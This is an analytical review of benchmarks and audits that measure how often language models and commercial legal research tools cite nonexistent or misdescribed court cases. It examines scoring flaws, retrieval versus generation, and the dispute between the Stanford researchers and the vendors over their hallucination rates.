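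None of the 21 models scored above 7 on either version. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 and 6.4. When an answer's 8 citations are compared with a list of 20, a score of 6.8 corresponds to about one match. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with four other models on all five tasks in the benchmark.

| Model | Finding the list | Completing the list | Detecting errors | Matching a case | Verifying a case |
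|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.8 | 1.7 | 55.0 | 74.0 | 88.3 |
| SaulLM-54B (legal model) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 82.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 43.4 | 39.0 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.1 | 4.5 | 58.1 | 53.4 | 90.8 |

A model could answer the New Jersey question well with cases that the court didn't cite, so the low scores in the first two columns don't mean that over 90% of the models' citations were useless. A court may also cite dozens of cases, some of them on procedural points not covered in a question of 60 to 100 words. Answers were also limited to 400 tokens, which leaves room for perhaps 15 or 20 full citations and may have cut off models that reason at length before answering.

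The matching rule adds errors. It counts a citation as correct if its text contains the reference on the list or is contained in it. One list includes *Rodriguez v. United States* as 135 S. Ct. 1609, so a model that cited the same decision in the Supreme Court's official reports, 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit. The rule would also accept an unrelated or invented reference such as 392 U.S. 157, because it begins with the same characters as 392 U.S. 1, which is on the New Jersey list.

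Every model scored so low that these flaws are unlikely to hide good recall. Chen and colleagues found that size helped only a little, with Llama-3.1-70B scoring 3.8 on finding the list and a version about a ninth of its size scoring 1.5. They conclude that models need access to a database more than extra capacity. The Australian results suggest that training on the task may also help, since LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 46% after such training. But that task asked for one case from a single state's courts, and the training had covered many of the answers.

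### Why 94% and 6.57% can both be true

Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate", which exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, at 89%. The formula is:

misleading answer rate = failed answers that name at least one case ÷ all failed answers

The rate is the share of failed answers that name a wrong case, where an answer fails if it scores 40 or less out of 100. It covers three tasks: finding the list, completing it, and matching a description to a case. The rate doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that failed once in 1,000 answers, and named a wrong case that time, would have a rate of 100%.

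The cases in a failed answer may also be real. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each time naming eight real cases, two of which are on the court's list of 20. Every answer has an F1 of 14 and fails, and because every answer names a case, the misleading answer rate is 100%. Liu and colleagues' method would give the same answers a hallucination rate of zero. Even an answer with eight correct citations would count as misleading if the court had cited 40 cases, because its F1 would be only 33.

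| | Dahl and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *LegalCiteBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases | The researchers, at random | The model | The model, but only the court's choices count |
| What counts as an error | Any false answer about the case | A citation that matches no case, or a name and reference from different cases | A failed answer that names any case |
| Share of what | All answers | All citations | Failed answers |
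| Reported rates | 58% to 88% | 1.23% to about 25% | 89% to nearly 100% |

Only Liu and colleagues report something close to a fabrication rate. Their rate leaves out misgrounded citations, so the share of citations a lawyer couldn't use must be higher.

Reviewers for Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of the citations that were not on the courts' lists into nonexistent cases, incorrect citations to real cases, irrelevant real cases, and real cases that might be relevant. The paper doesn't report how many citations fell into each category, so it gives no fabrication rate.

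### Telling the model not to guess

Chen and colleagues tested whether a prompt could make models abstain. They told the models not to guess if uncertain of the exact citation, and to say that the citation could not be verified. Three fairly small open models answered all 9,798 questions in the two list tasks with and without this instruction.

| Model | Abstained without the instruction | Abstained with it | Misleading answer rate with it |
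|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.2% | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 37.3% | 62.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 1.7% | 98.3% |

In each row, the last two figures add up to 100% because nearly every answer failed. The misleading answer rate in this test is the share of answers without an abstention, so its decline isn't evidence of improvement separate from the rise in abstentions. The instruction didn't make the citations more accurate, which is unsurprising because it gave the models no new information about cases.

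The models were almost always wrong, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have abstained nearly every time. The best of the three abstained a little over a third of the time. The test can't show whether the models abstained on the right questions, because they answered so few correctly to begin with. Qwen3-14B answered about 0.1% of the questions correctly, or about ten, without the instruction and 0.0% with it. Testing whether abstention is selective would require questions that a model gets right perhaps half the time.

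The same experiment also raises doubts about the scoring. In the main results, GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Qwen3-14B averaged 4.4 out of 100 on the two list tasks. In the abstention test, Qwen3-32B was the judge, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.1 on the same questions before the researchers added the instruction. Part of the difference may come from counting malformed judgments as failures. Either way, changing the judge moved Qwen3-14B's score by more than the gap between most models in the main results, so their exact ranking on these tasks means little.

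The benchmark's scoring for case matching also discourages abstention, because a wrong case earns 2 points out of 5 and a missing answer earns none. This encourages guessing even more than the right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

### Is checking a citation easier than writing one?

The models scored much higher on the benchmark's other three tasks, though the scoring rules account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues conclude from the scores that verification is easier than generation. This matters because a model that can recognize false citations could check its own drafts.

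In the case-matching task, the model receives an anonymized description of a dispute and must name the case it came from. The judge awards 5 points for the right case and 2 for a wrong one, then converts the result to a score out of 100. A model that named a wrong case every time would score 40, and 18 of the 21 models scored close to that, between 34 and 44. According to another passage in the paper, unrelated cases earn no points, but the cluster around 40 suggests that the judge did award them points. GPT-5-mini's score of 74 looks like real success. If all its answers earned either 5 points or 2, it identified about 57% of the cases.

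The question's wording may have misled the other models. It asks for precedents on similar issues, but the expected answer is the case that the description is based on. One description concerns a blood sample that police took from an unconscious driver without a warrant. A lawyer could sensibly answer with *Missouri v. McNeely*, a leading Supreme Court decision on warrantless blood tests, but only *State v. Romano*, the North Carolina case behind the description, earns full marks.

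For error detection, the model reads a paragraph with one citation and judges whether it is correct. The researchers altered the citation's volume, page or reporter series in some paragraphs. The table shows the points converted to a score out of 100.

| Model's answer | Citation is correct | Citation is altered |
|---|---|---|
| "There is an error", without the right correction | 40 | 40 |
| "There is an error", with the right correction | not applicable | 100 |
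| "The citation is correct" | 100 | 20 |

A model that always claimed an error and never corrected it would score 40, whatever the mix of paragraphs. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. If we rescale the scores so that 40 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 44.9 becomes about 8, close to its 6.8 for finding the court's list. A model that always approved the citation would score 60 if half the paragraphs were correct, which is higher than every model except SaulLM-54B. Even SaulLM's 75.6 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the actual split, and a model that approved everything would match that score if about 70% of the citations were correct.

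Models score highest on case verification, from 67 to 96. The model reads a short legal analysis and must decide whether the case cited at the end is the right one, and name the right case if it isn't. In the paper's example, the analysis opens with a Utah Supreme Court decision about the estate of Gordon Warren Womack and ends with the question of whether the writer can cite a Kansas hospital case for the same principle. The correct answer is the Womack case, so a model can get full marks by noticing that the two names differ and copying the first one.

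The researchers also chose the wrong cases at random, so many of them, like the Kansas one, must be obviously out of place. Nothing in the test is as difficult as deciding between *Leichhardt* and *Herning*. This may explain why Mistral-7B had the highest score and why a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 points. Comparing two names in a paragraph is a useful skill for a citation checker, but it doesn't require memory of case law.

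Two tasks in Dahl and colleagues' study are a better test of checking from memory, though only for older models, because the model had only to answer yes or no and the question didn't reveal the answer. When asked whether a real case existed, GPT-3.5 was wrong at most 3% of the time, largely because it tended to answer yes about any case, including fake ones. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, all four models were wrong between 45% and 50% of the time, little better than guessing.

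In principle, checking citations could still be easier than writing them. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, errors in writing are at least about twice as common as errors in judging. *LegalCiteBench* can't confirm this for legal citations, because its writing tasks give no credit for a wrong case while its checking tasks give partial credit for most wrong answers. A fair comparison would use the same citations for both tasks. Researchers could have a model write citations, mix them with an equal number of similar-looking real ones, and ask the same model to pick out the false ones without a database, giving no partial credit.

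## Models given a fixed collection to choose from or write from

A model invents far fewer citations when it can read the right cases, even if nothing restricts its wording. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4o wrote the next paragraph of American judgments from memory. About 71% of its citations appeared neither in the earlier part of the judgment nor among the cases the judge went on to cite. When GPT-4o could read the cases the judge went on to cite, the share fell to about 6%. The researchers supplied those cases, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could find them. Systems that have to find the authority themselves often fail, even when they can only answer from a fixed collection.

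### Choosing a quoted passage

Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023), in *LePaRD*, took quotations from 1.7 million US federal court opinions and matched 4.3 million of them to the sentences they came from in earlier cases. A system reads up to 300 words before a quotation and has to pick the quoted sentence from a pool of the 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 most-quoted ones. Its output is fully restricted because it can only return a sentence from the pool.

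The researchers compared search with classification, using small language models from around 2020. The search methods compare the judge's text with the text of each passage. A classifier represents each passage by a label, without using its text, and learns from examples which label goes with which kind of context.

| Method | 10,000 passages: first answer / first ten | 50,000 passages: first answer / first ten |
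|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5.0% / 19.5% | 3.4% / 13.5% |
| SBERT embedding, as released | 3.8% / 17.7% | 2.3% / 10.7% |
| SBERT embedding, trained on the task | 9.0% / 44.8% | 5.0% / 25.9% |
| LEGAL-BERT classifier | 16.7% / 47.7% | 8.8% / 25.2% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 19.7% / 59.1% | 12.3% / 39.3% |

The classifiers resemble the small models that Han and colleagues trained on Australian citations, which also learned to predict a case from a passage without reading the case. But a classifier can only choose from its list, so it can't fabricate a citation even though it answers from memory. However, it can't name a new precedent until someone retrains it, and it has few examples to learn from when judges have rarely quoted a passage. In the full dataset, 64% of passages are quoted only once.

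Scores fall as the pool grows, but a larger pool can still be more useful. The 10,000-passage version contains about 520,000 of the dataset's 4.3 million quotations, or 12%, and the 50,000-passage version contains about 24%. If a lawyer needed a random quotation from the whole dataset, the DistilBERT classifier would include it in its first ten answers about 0.12 × 0.59 = 7% of the time with the smaller pool and 0.24 × 0.39 = 9% with the larger one.

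A model can also write freely without any of its text reaching the user. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *GuRE*, trained SaulLM-7B to write the passage that a judge would quote next, then used this text only as a search query. With 10,000 passages, BM25 had the right one among its first ten results 28% of the time with the original query and 62% with the rewritten one. Queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote without training reached only 35% or 36%. The trained model had probably learned many of the passages by heart, since the same 10,000 recur throughout its training data and its wording closely matched theirs. (The 62% isn't comparable with the classifier's 59%, because BM25 alone scored 28% in one study and 20% in the other.)

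One of the printed examples suggests the test is easier than real research. The judge's text ends with a citation to *Thompson Medical v. Pfizer*, a trademark case, and the passage to find appears to come from the same case. A trained model can learn to connect the case name with the passage. BM25 gets no help from the name, because the pool contains only single sentences. This may explain some of the classifiers' lead.

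### Why BM25 wins some tests and loses others

In prior-case retrieval, the query is a whole judgment, and the system ranks earlier cases by relevance to it. *LLM-based Embedders for Prior Case Retrieval* (Premasiri, Ranasinghe and Mitkov, 2025) tested three embeddings from large language models, all near the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024. The systems could again return only cases from the collection.

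The score is mean average precision. For each relevant case, it takes the share of results ranked at or above that case that are relevant, and averages these shares. If a query has two relevant cases and the system ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

| Dataset | Average query | Cases in collection | BM25 | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-PCR (India) | 6,766 words | 1,727 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
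| IRLeD (India) | 7,801 words | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| COLIEE 2022 (Canada) | 5,107 words | 1,263 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| MUSER (China) | 1,993 words | 1,038 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Of the three embeddings Premasiri and colleagues tested, the best beat BM25 on every dataset. On the Chinese cases, one of the others tied with BM25 and the third did worse, so their conclusion that the embeddings beat BM25 on every dataset holds only for the best one. In the Australian study, BM25 beat embeddings. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

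One is the length of the query. *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) tested BM25 with queries of 100 to 1,000 words from American judgments, and BM25 did best at 300 words. Longer queries bring in words from other issues. In one failed search, the top result was a case that used the company name Elk Run 45 times. The Australian queries are only two sentences long, so most of their words concern the point that needs a citation. But length can't explain everything, because IL-PCR and IRLeD both use very long Indian judgments, and the embeddings' lead is 0.31 on one and 0.07 on the other.

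Results also depend on the embedding model. In CLERC's search test of 1.84 million documents, BM25 retrieved 11.7% of the right cases in its first ten results, small general-purpose embedding models retrieved between 2% and 9%, and a legal model that the researchers trained on the task retrieved 23%. LePaRD reports the same order, with BM25 slightly ahead of an embedding model not trained on the task and far behind a trained one. Premasiri and colleagues used much larger models that can process most judgments whole. Yet Han and colleagues used a large commercial embedding model in their preprint, so a weak model is a less likely explanation for the Australian result.

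The third difference is the indexed text. Premasiri and colleagues indexed whole judgments, while the best Australian index held judges' reasons for citing each case. That text probably overlaps with the test passages, which would favor BM25. The short queries and this index together seem the most likely explanation, but nobody has varied one factor at a time. For a lawyer drafting a paragraph, the Australian and CLERC queries are closer to real use than a finished judgment of 7,000 words. A developer can also run both kinds of search and combine the candidates.

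### Writing with the judge's cases in hand

CLERC's second task tests writing. The model reads a judgment up to a certain paragraph, along with the most relevant passage from each case that the judge cited in that paragraph, and then writes the paragraph itself. Nothing restricts the output, so this is retrieval-augmented generation with the search already done perfectly. Hou and colleagues measured three things:

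- citation recall = citations on the judge's list ÷ length of the list
- citation precision = citations on the judge's list ÷ all citations written
- false positive rate = citations neither on the list nor in the earlier text ÷ all citations written

Suppose the judge cited four cases and the model writes five citations. Three are among the judge's four, one repeats a case from earlier in the judgment, and one comes from somewhere else. Recall is 75%, precision is 60% and the false positive rate is 20%.

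The researchers ran four models from 2024 on 1,000 paragraphs, with and without the text of the cited cases.

| Model | Recall: with / without | Precision: with / without | False positives: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9% / 3.3% | 52.8% / 7.7% | 6.4% / 71.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.6% / 0.1% | 33.4% / 0.8% | 4.6% / 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% / 0.3% | 32.7% / 0.7% | 5.3% / 25.3% |
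| Gemma-1.1-7B | 37.2% / 0.0% | 36.6% / 0.0% | 4.3% / 84.6% |

When the models were not given the cases, Llama-3-8B had a false positive rate of 7%, against 71% for GPT-4o. Fewer than 1% of Llama-3-8B's citations were on the judge's list, so over 90% must have repeated cases from earlier in the judgment. Such citations are safe but rarely the right ones for the paragraph. GPT-4o instead generated new authorities from memory, and most were wrong.

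A false positive may be a fabricated citation, but it may also be a real case that the model reproduced from its training data or copied from a supplied passage that cites it. Fabricated references will almost always count as false positives, so 6.4% is close to an upper limit on how often GPT-4o invented references when it was given the cases. The true figure could be much lower.

These scores don't measure whether a case supports the sentence that cites it. In one example, the judge cited *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber Co.* to show that being a corporate officer doesn't protect someone from liability. Llama-3-8B cited the same page after repeating the judgment's earlier definition of "fiduciary". It gets full credit for the citation, although its sentence makes a different point from the judge's.

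### What goes wrong when the cases are right

Some of the same researchers examined these paragraphs more closely in *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024). They call any difference between the model's paragraph and the judge's a "gap", because a good paragraph needn't match the original. They sort the gaps into three kinds and treat only two as hallucinations. The table shows the share of each model's 500 paragraphs that contain each kind of gap.

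| Kind of gap | Examples | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different arrangement (acceptable) | Discussing cases one by one that the judge listed together | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Wrong citation content | A claim the case doesn't support; a citation that is invented, out of place or missing | 61.5% | 60.9% |
| Faulty writing | Repetition, wrong citation format, informal style, ending the judgment too soon | 24.8% | 25.2% |
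| Wrong content, faulty writing or both | | 79.5% | 82.1% |

The figure of about 80% covers much more than false citations, including paragraphs that repeat a sentence or leave out a case. It is a rough estimate because a language model sorted the paragraphs. The researchers tested their detectors on only 20 paragraphs that they had labeled with a law professor, and the best F1 score was 67%. For the full run they chose Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 model, to save money, although GPT-4o had been more precise in the test and Mistral-Nemo tended to report too many gaps. The researchers still think the true rate is above 80%, because all their detectors missed some of the faulty writing.

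One of their examples shows that a paragraph with the right references can still contain serious errors. A driver had died while a family was suing him, and the court had to decide whether a 90-day limit for naming a substitute had started to run. The judge cited *Roscoe v. Roscoe*, 379 F.2d 94, to show that courts should apply the rule generously. The model gave the same volume and page but attributed the decision to the federal appeals court in Chicago instead of the one in Washington, D.C. It then adapted text from the judge's own earlier paragraphs and presented it as a quotation from *Roscoe*. A program that looked up the reference would find a real and relevant case.

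### Separating search failures from writing failures

A wrong answer may come from the search or from the model that writes the answer. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) separates the two with a factorial design. It pairs each of three embedding models, used for the search, with each of two writing models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and gives all six pairs the same 100 questions. Comparing pairs that differ in only one model isolates that model's effect. The systems searched 4,876 passages from a guide to criminal law for judges in Victoria, Australia, and then wrote their answers freely, but the test doesn't count false case citations.

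GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and each failure went into the first category that fitted:

1. Hallucination: the retrieved passages don't support the answer, even if it happens to be correct.
2. Retrieval failure: the passages support the answer, but it is wrong and the search missed the right passage.
3. Reasoning failure: the passages support the answer, but it is wrong although the search found the right passage.

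The last column below combines retrieval and reasoning failures, giving ranges derived from the other figures. For example, GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's embedding gave 24 wrong answers. Up to 13 of them could be hallucinations, which leaves between 11 and 24 retrieval or reasoning failures.

| Writing model | Embedding model | Right passage found | Correct | Hallucination | Retrieval or reasoning failure |
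|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 | 86% | 95% | 5% | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 4% | 19–23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 8% | 17–25% |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 | 86% | 93% | 3% | 4–7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76% | 13% | 11–24% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 73% | 18% | 9–27% |

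The search clearly affected correctness more than the writing model did. Replacing OpenAI's embedding with Kanon 2 raised the share of correct answers by 17.5 percentage points on average, while changing the writing model made a difference of less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. This agrees with the Australian results, where the search also caused most of the errors.

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval failures trigger many hallucinations. Their results support this for GPT-5.2, which hallucinated in 3% of answers with the best search and 13% to 18% with the others. The evidence is weak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hallucinated slightly less with OpenAI's embedding than with Kanon 2, although OpenAI's embedding found the right passage far less often. The OpenAI and Gemini embeddings also found the right passage about equally often but led to different hallucination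 rates, so either something else about the retrieved passages matters or the difference is partly chance.

The two researchers disclose that they founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2. They also wrote the questions to share as few words as possible with the right passages. This is a fair test of whether a search can match by meaning, but it may exaggerate the advantage a lawyer would see with ordinary questions. The researchers have released the data and code, so others can check the ranking.

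### Retrieving first or revising afterward

A system can retrieve legal sources before it writes an answer, or write the answer first and then revise it using the sources. In CitaLaw, Zhang and colleagues compared the two orders on 1,000 Chinese legal questions, half from the public and half from the national qualification exam for lawyers. In both, the attached citations come from a fixed collection, but the model can word the answer freely.

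The table gives scores out of 100 on the exam questions for two models from 2024. "Decision" measures how closely the answer's legal conclusion matches the reference answer. The other two scores measure how well the cited statute, or the ruling in the cited case, supports the sentence that cites it.

| Model | Measure | No sources | Sources first | Revised afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Decision | 70.3 | 77.7 | 72.0 |
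| Llama3-8B | Support from statute | 63.5 | 73.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama3-8B | Support from case | 65.5 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | Decision | 78.5 | 81.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Support from statute | 68.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Support from case | 69.7 | 70.0 | 73.6 |

Retrieving sources before answering gave better legal conclusions with both models. Revising the answer afterward gave better support from cases, though only slightly for Llama3. Zhang and colleagues say that revision generally improves the match between answers and sources, but for statutes this was true only of Qwen2. Llama3 did better when it retrieved sources first, on the public's questions as well.

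For the answers in the "no sources" column, the model wrote from memory and the software added citations afterward. Support from cases was at most four points lower than in the other designs. A system can therefore make an answer look well sourced when no source influenced it.

A model restricted to a fixed collection can still cite something other than a decided case if the collection includes other material. Zhang and colleagues, for example, supplemented the precedents in their collection with question-and-answer pairs from datasets for training legal models.

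### Complete collections and single right answers

The answer is always available in these tests. LePaRD draws its questions only from passages in the pool, CLERC's writing task supplies the judge's own cases, and Butler and Butler wrote each question from a passage in their collection. The prior-case collections hold at most 2,000 cases, a tiny fraction of what a lawyer has to search. As in the Australian benchmark, every question has a right answer, so these tests can't measure whether a system abstains when it should.

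Most of these benchmarks also count only what one court cited as correct. A lawyer who reviewed 100 LePaRD examples found that in 99 the context was enough to show that the quoted passage was relevant, but this doesn't show that the other passages were irrelevant. Courts repeat standard sentences in many opinions, such as the trademark test of whether ordinary buyers are likely to be confused, so a passage from a different opinion could also be relevant.

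Legal RAG Bench allows a rough measure of this problem because it grades the answer separately from the search. With OpenAI's embedding, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 of 100 questions correctly, although the search found the designated passage for only 52. At least 25 correct answers were therefore produced without that passage. Only 4 of the 100 answers lacked support in the retrieved text, so at least 21 of those 25 were supported by other passages, and a test that scored only the search would have counted them as failures.

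Newer datasets try to resemble real legal research more closely. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) criticizes the task of reproducing a judgment's references as artificial and instead pairs simulated research questions with expert-annotated answers. *LegalPincite* builds on a dataset that includes the European court's own citations and 890 relevance judgments by two legal experts. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) classifies LePaRD and CLERC as lacking real queries and manually verified answers. Its released queries average nine words, far shorter than those in either dataset, and each has about three correct paragraphs.

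## Audits of legal research products and trials with their users

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal research companies, sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a 2024 test, two of these tools each gave false or misgrounded answers to 17% of questions, compared with 33% for a third tool and 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Few of those errors seem to have been invented cases, but the published rates don't separate them. Later tests covered law students working with a RAG tool, and also ChatGPT with web search, which was about as accurate as three specialist products.

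### Three products and GPT-4 on the same questions

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters' own guides and articles for lawyers. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same questions without any documents. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't later select the ones the products answered badly.

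- General research (80 questions): for example, problems from practice bar exams, or how one Supreme Court decision treated another.
- A particular place or time (70): points on which federal appeals courts disagree, recent changes in the law, and local court rules.
- False premises (22): one question asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.
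- Factual recall (30): the author, year or citation of a given case.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They called an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement. A correct answer counted as misgrounded if any main claim had a misgrounded citation, and as ungrounded if any main claim had no citation. The three final categories combine these labels:

- accurate = correct, with citations that support it
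- incomplete = a refusal, an irrelevant answer, or a correct answer without the necessary citations
- hallucinated = incorrect or misgrounded

The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product (2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
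| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it left most questions without a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4. GPT-4 also gave more accurate answers than Westlaw's tool, although it had no database. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary so that it would give definite answers with citations, as the legal products do. This probably made it guess at some questions it would otherwise have declined to answer.

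Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers were 350 words long and its error rate per word stayed the same, about 31% of its complete answers would contain an error. Length would then explain less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

Two sets of ten factual questions come closest to comparing answers from a model's memory with answers from a database. Questions in one set asked who wrote a court's majority opinion, and those in the other asked for a case's full citation.

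| Product | Author: right / incomplete / hallucinated | Citation: right / incomplete / hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 3 / 7 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 1 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 1 / 9 / 0 | 1 / 5 / 4 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 0 / 9 / 1 | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| GPT-4, no documents | 1 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 4 / 6 |

Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 each named one author correctly, but GPT-4's other nine answers were false, while those from Westlaw's tool were incomplete. The citation results are harder to interpret because the graders applied the standard American citation manual strictly and counted a missing court or year as an error, so a "hallucinated" citation may still lead to the right case. Ten questions are also too few to rank the products.

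### Misdescribed cases and invented ones

The headline rates combine false statements about the law, real sources that don't support a claim, and sources that don't exist. The graders had a label for answers that cite a nonexistent source, but they checked sources only when the answer was otherwise correct. If an answer made a false statement and cited an invented case for it, they labeled it only "incorrect". Even a full count of the nonexistent-source label would therefore miss some fabricated citations.

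The examples suggest that most of the errors were something other than invented cases. Magesh and colleagues explain 20 hallucinated answers from the three legal products in detail, and none of the explanations describes an invented case. The closest is a Westlaw answer that attributes a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules. Because the researchers chose them, the examples don't show how often the products invent cases. A footnote mentions a law professor's report that in early 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025. Such citations must have been wrong in some way, so the product could sometimes produce a false reference.

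Two of the examples show how a citation to a real case can mislead. The first concerns *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision about fraudulent loans. A court subtracts the value of any property returned to the lender from what the borrower has to repay. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* as establishing that the lender's receipt of the collateral counts as a return of part of the loan. *Robers* held that it does not, because the property that matters is the money the bank lost, not the collateral.

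In the second, Lexis+ AI said California lets police search a car for identification without a warrant when the driver can't produce any. It named *In re Arturo D.*, which had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. But *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer who checked only whether *Lopez* was real and still good law would find nothing wrong.

The products display the documents that their searches return, so the researchers could estimate what caused the errors. An error could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and faulty reasoning to 28%. For Westlaw the figures were 20% and 61%, so its model often misread relevant documents, and a better search alone would probably not have fixed the 2024 product. Butler and Butler found that changing the search mattered far more than changing the writing model, but they used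 newer models and a single guide to criminal law.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports critics' objection that the researchers had compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which is limited to practical guides. One of the study's examples was a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She didn't dissent, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a law firm, asked Westlaw's tool the same question and got the right answer.

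Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then provided access, and the researchers added the results on May 30, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024). Westlaw's tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also almost twice as many hallucinated ones.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask.

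We can partly check this explanation against the study's counts. The least typical questions are probably those that contain false premises, ask for factual recall, ask how one Supreme Court case treated another, or include irrelevant text. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 18 of these 82 questions, or 22%. On the other 120, which cover bar exam problems, legal rules and doctrines, and disputed or changing law, it hallucinated on 48, or 40%. Leaving out the least typical questions therefore raises the tool's hallucination rate. Customers may still ask easier questions than these, and Thomson Reuters may have graded more leniently. Outsiders can't check either possibility without seeing the company's questions and grades.

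Magesh and colleagues reply that they were testing the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating the error rate for all customers. They chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research on those. Only the vendors know what questions customers ask.

LexisNexis objected on other grounds. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had used a broader definition of hallucination than the company's and had tested an older version of Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis had released a new version in late April 2024, just as the tests of its product were ending. The company says in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) that it promises real sources for linked citations, not perfect answers, and that users should check any citation without a link.

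Magesh and colleagues respond that a tool could keep this promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. In one test, they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by another judge.

Much of this dispute is about what each side was measuring. Thomson Reuters had said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but Dahn was talking mainly about made-up case names and statutes. The claim could therefore be true of a product that misdescribes real cases in a third of its answers. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later proposed replacing "hallucination" with "error", partly because customers may worry even more about real cases that are wrong for their question.

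He also disagrees with the Stanford researchers about which errors are dangerous, though both sides agree that lawyers have to read the cited cases. He thinks a reference that doesn't support an otherwise correct answer does little harm, because researchers notice the problem when they read the source. He considers entirely wrong answers rare but more serious, since reading the cited sources doesn't always expose them. A lawyer who opened the case cited in the *Robers* answer would quickly discover that the answer is wrong on the main point. She would also catch the error in the *Arturo D.* answer if she read *Lopez* itself and not just its status in a citator.

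### How the vendors say their products work

The companies publish few technical details, but their descriptions suggest that the products retrieve sources before writing and run checks afterward. The middle column below contains vendors' claims, not independent findings.

| Stage | Vendor's claim | What it can do for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Search first | Thomson Reuters supplies relevant cases, statutes and regulations and tells the model to rely on them; LexisNexis draws on its own legal content | Makes recall from memory less necessary, but leaves the wording free |
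| Check afterward | LexisNexis validates citations with Shepard's, its citator | Can catch invented and overruled cases, but not a real case cited for the wrong point |
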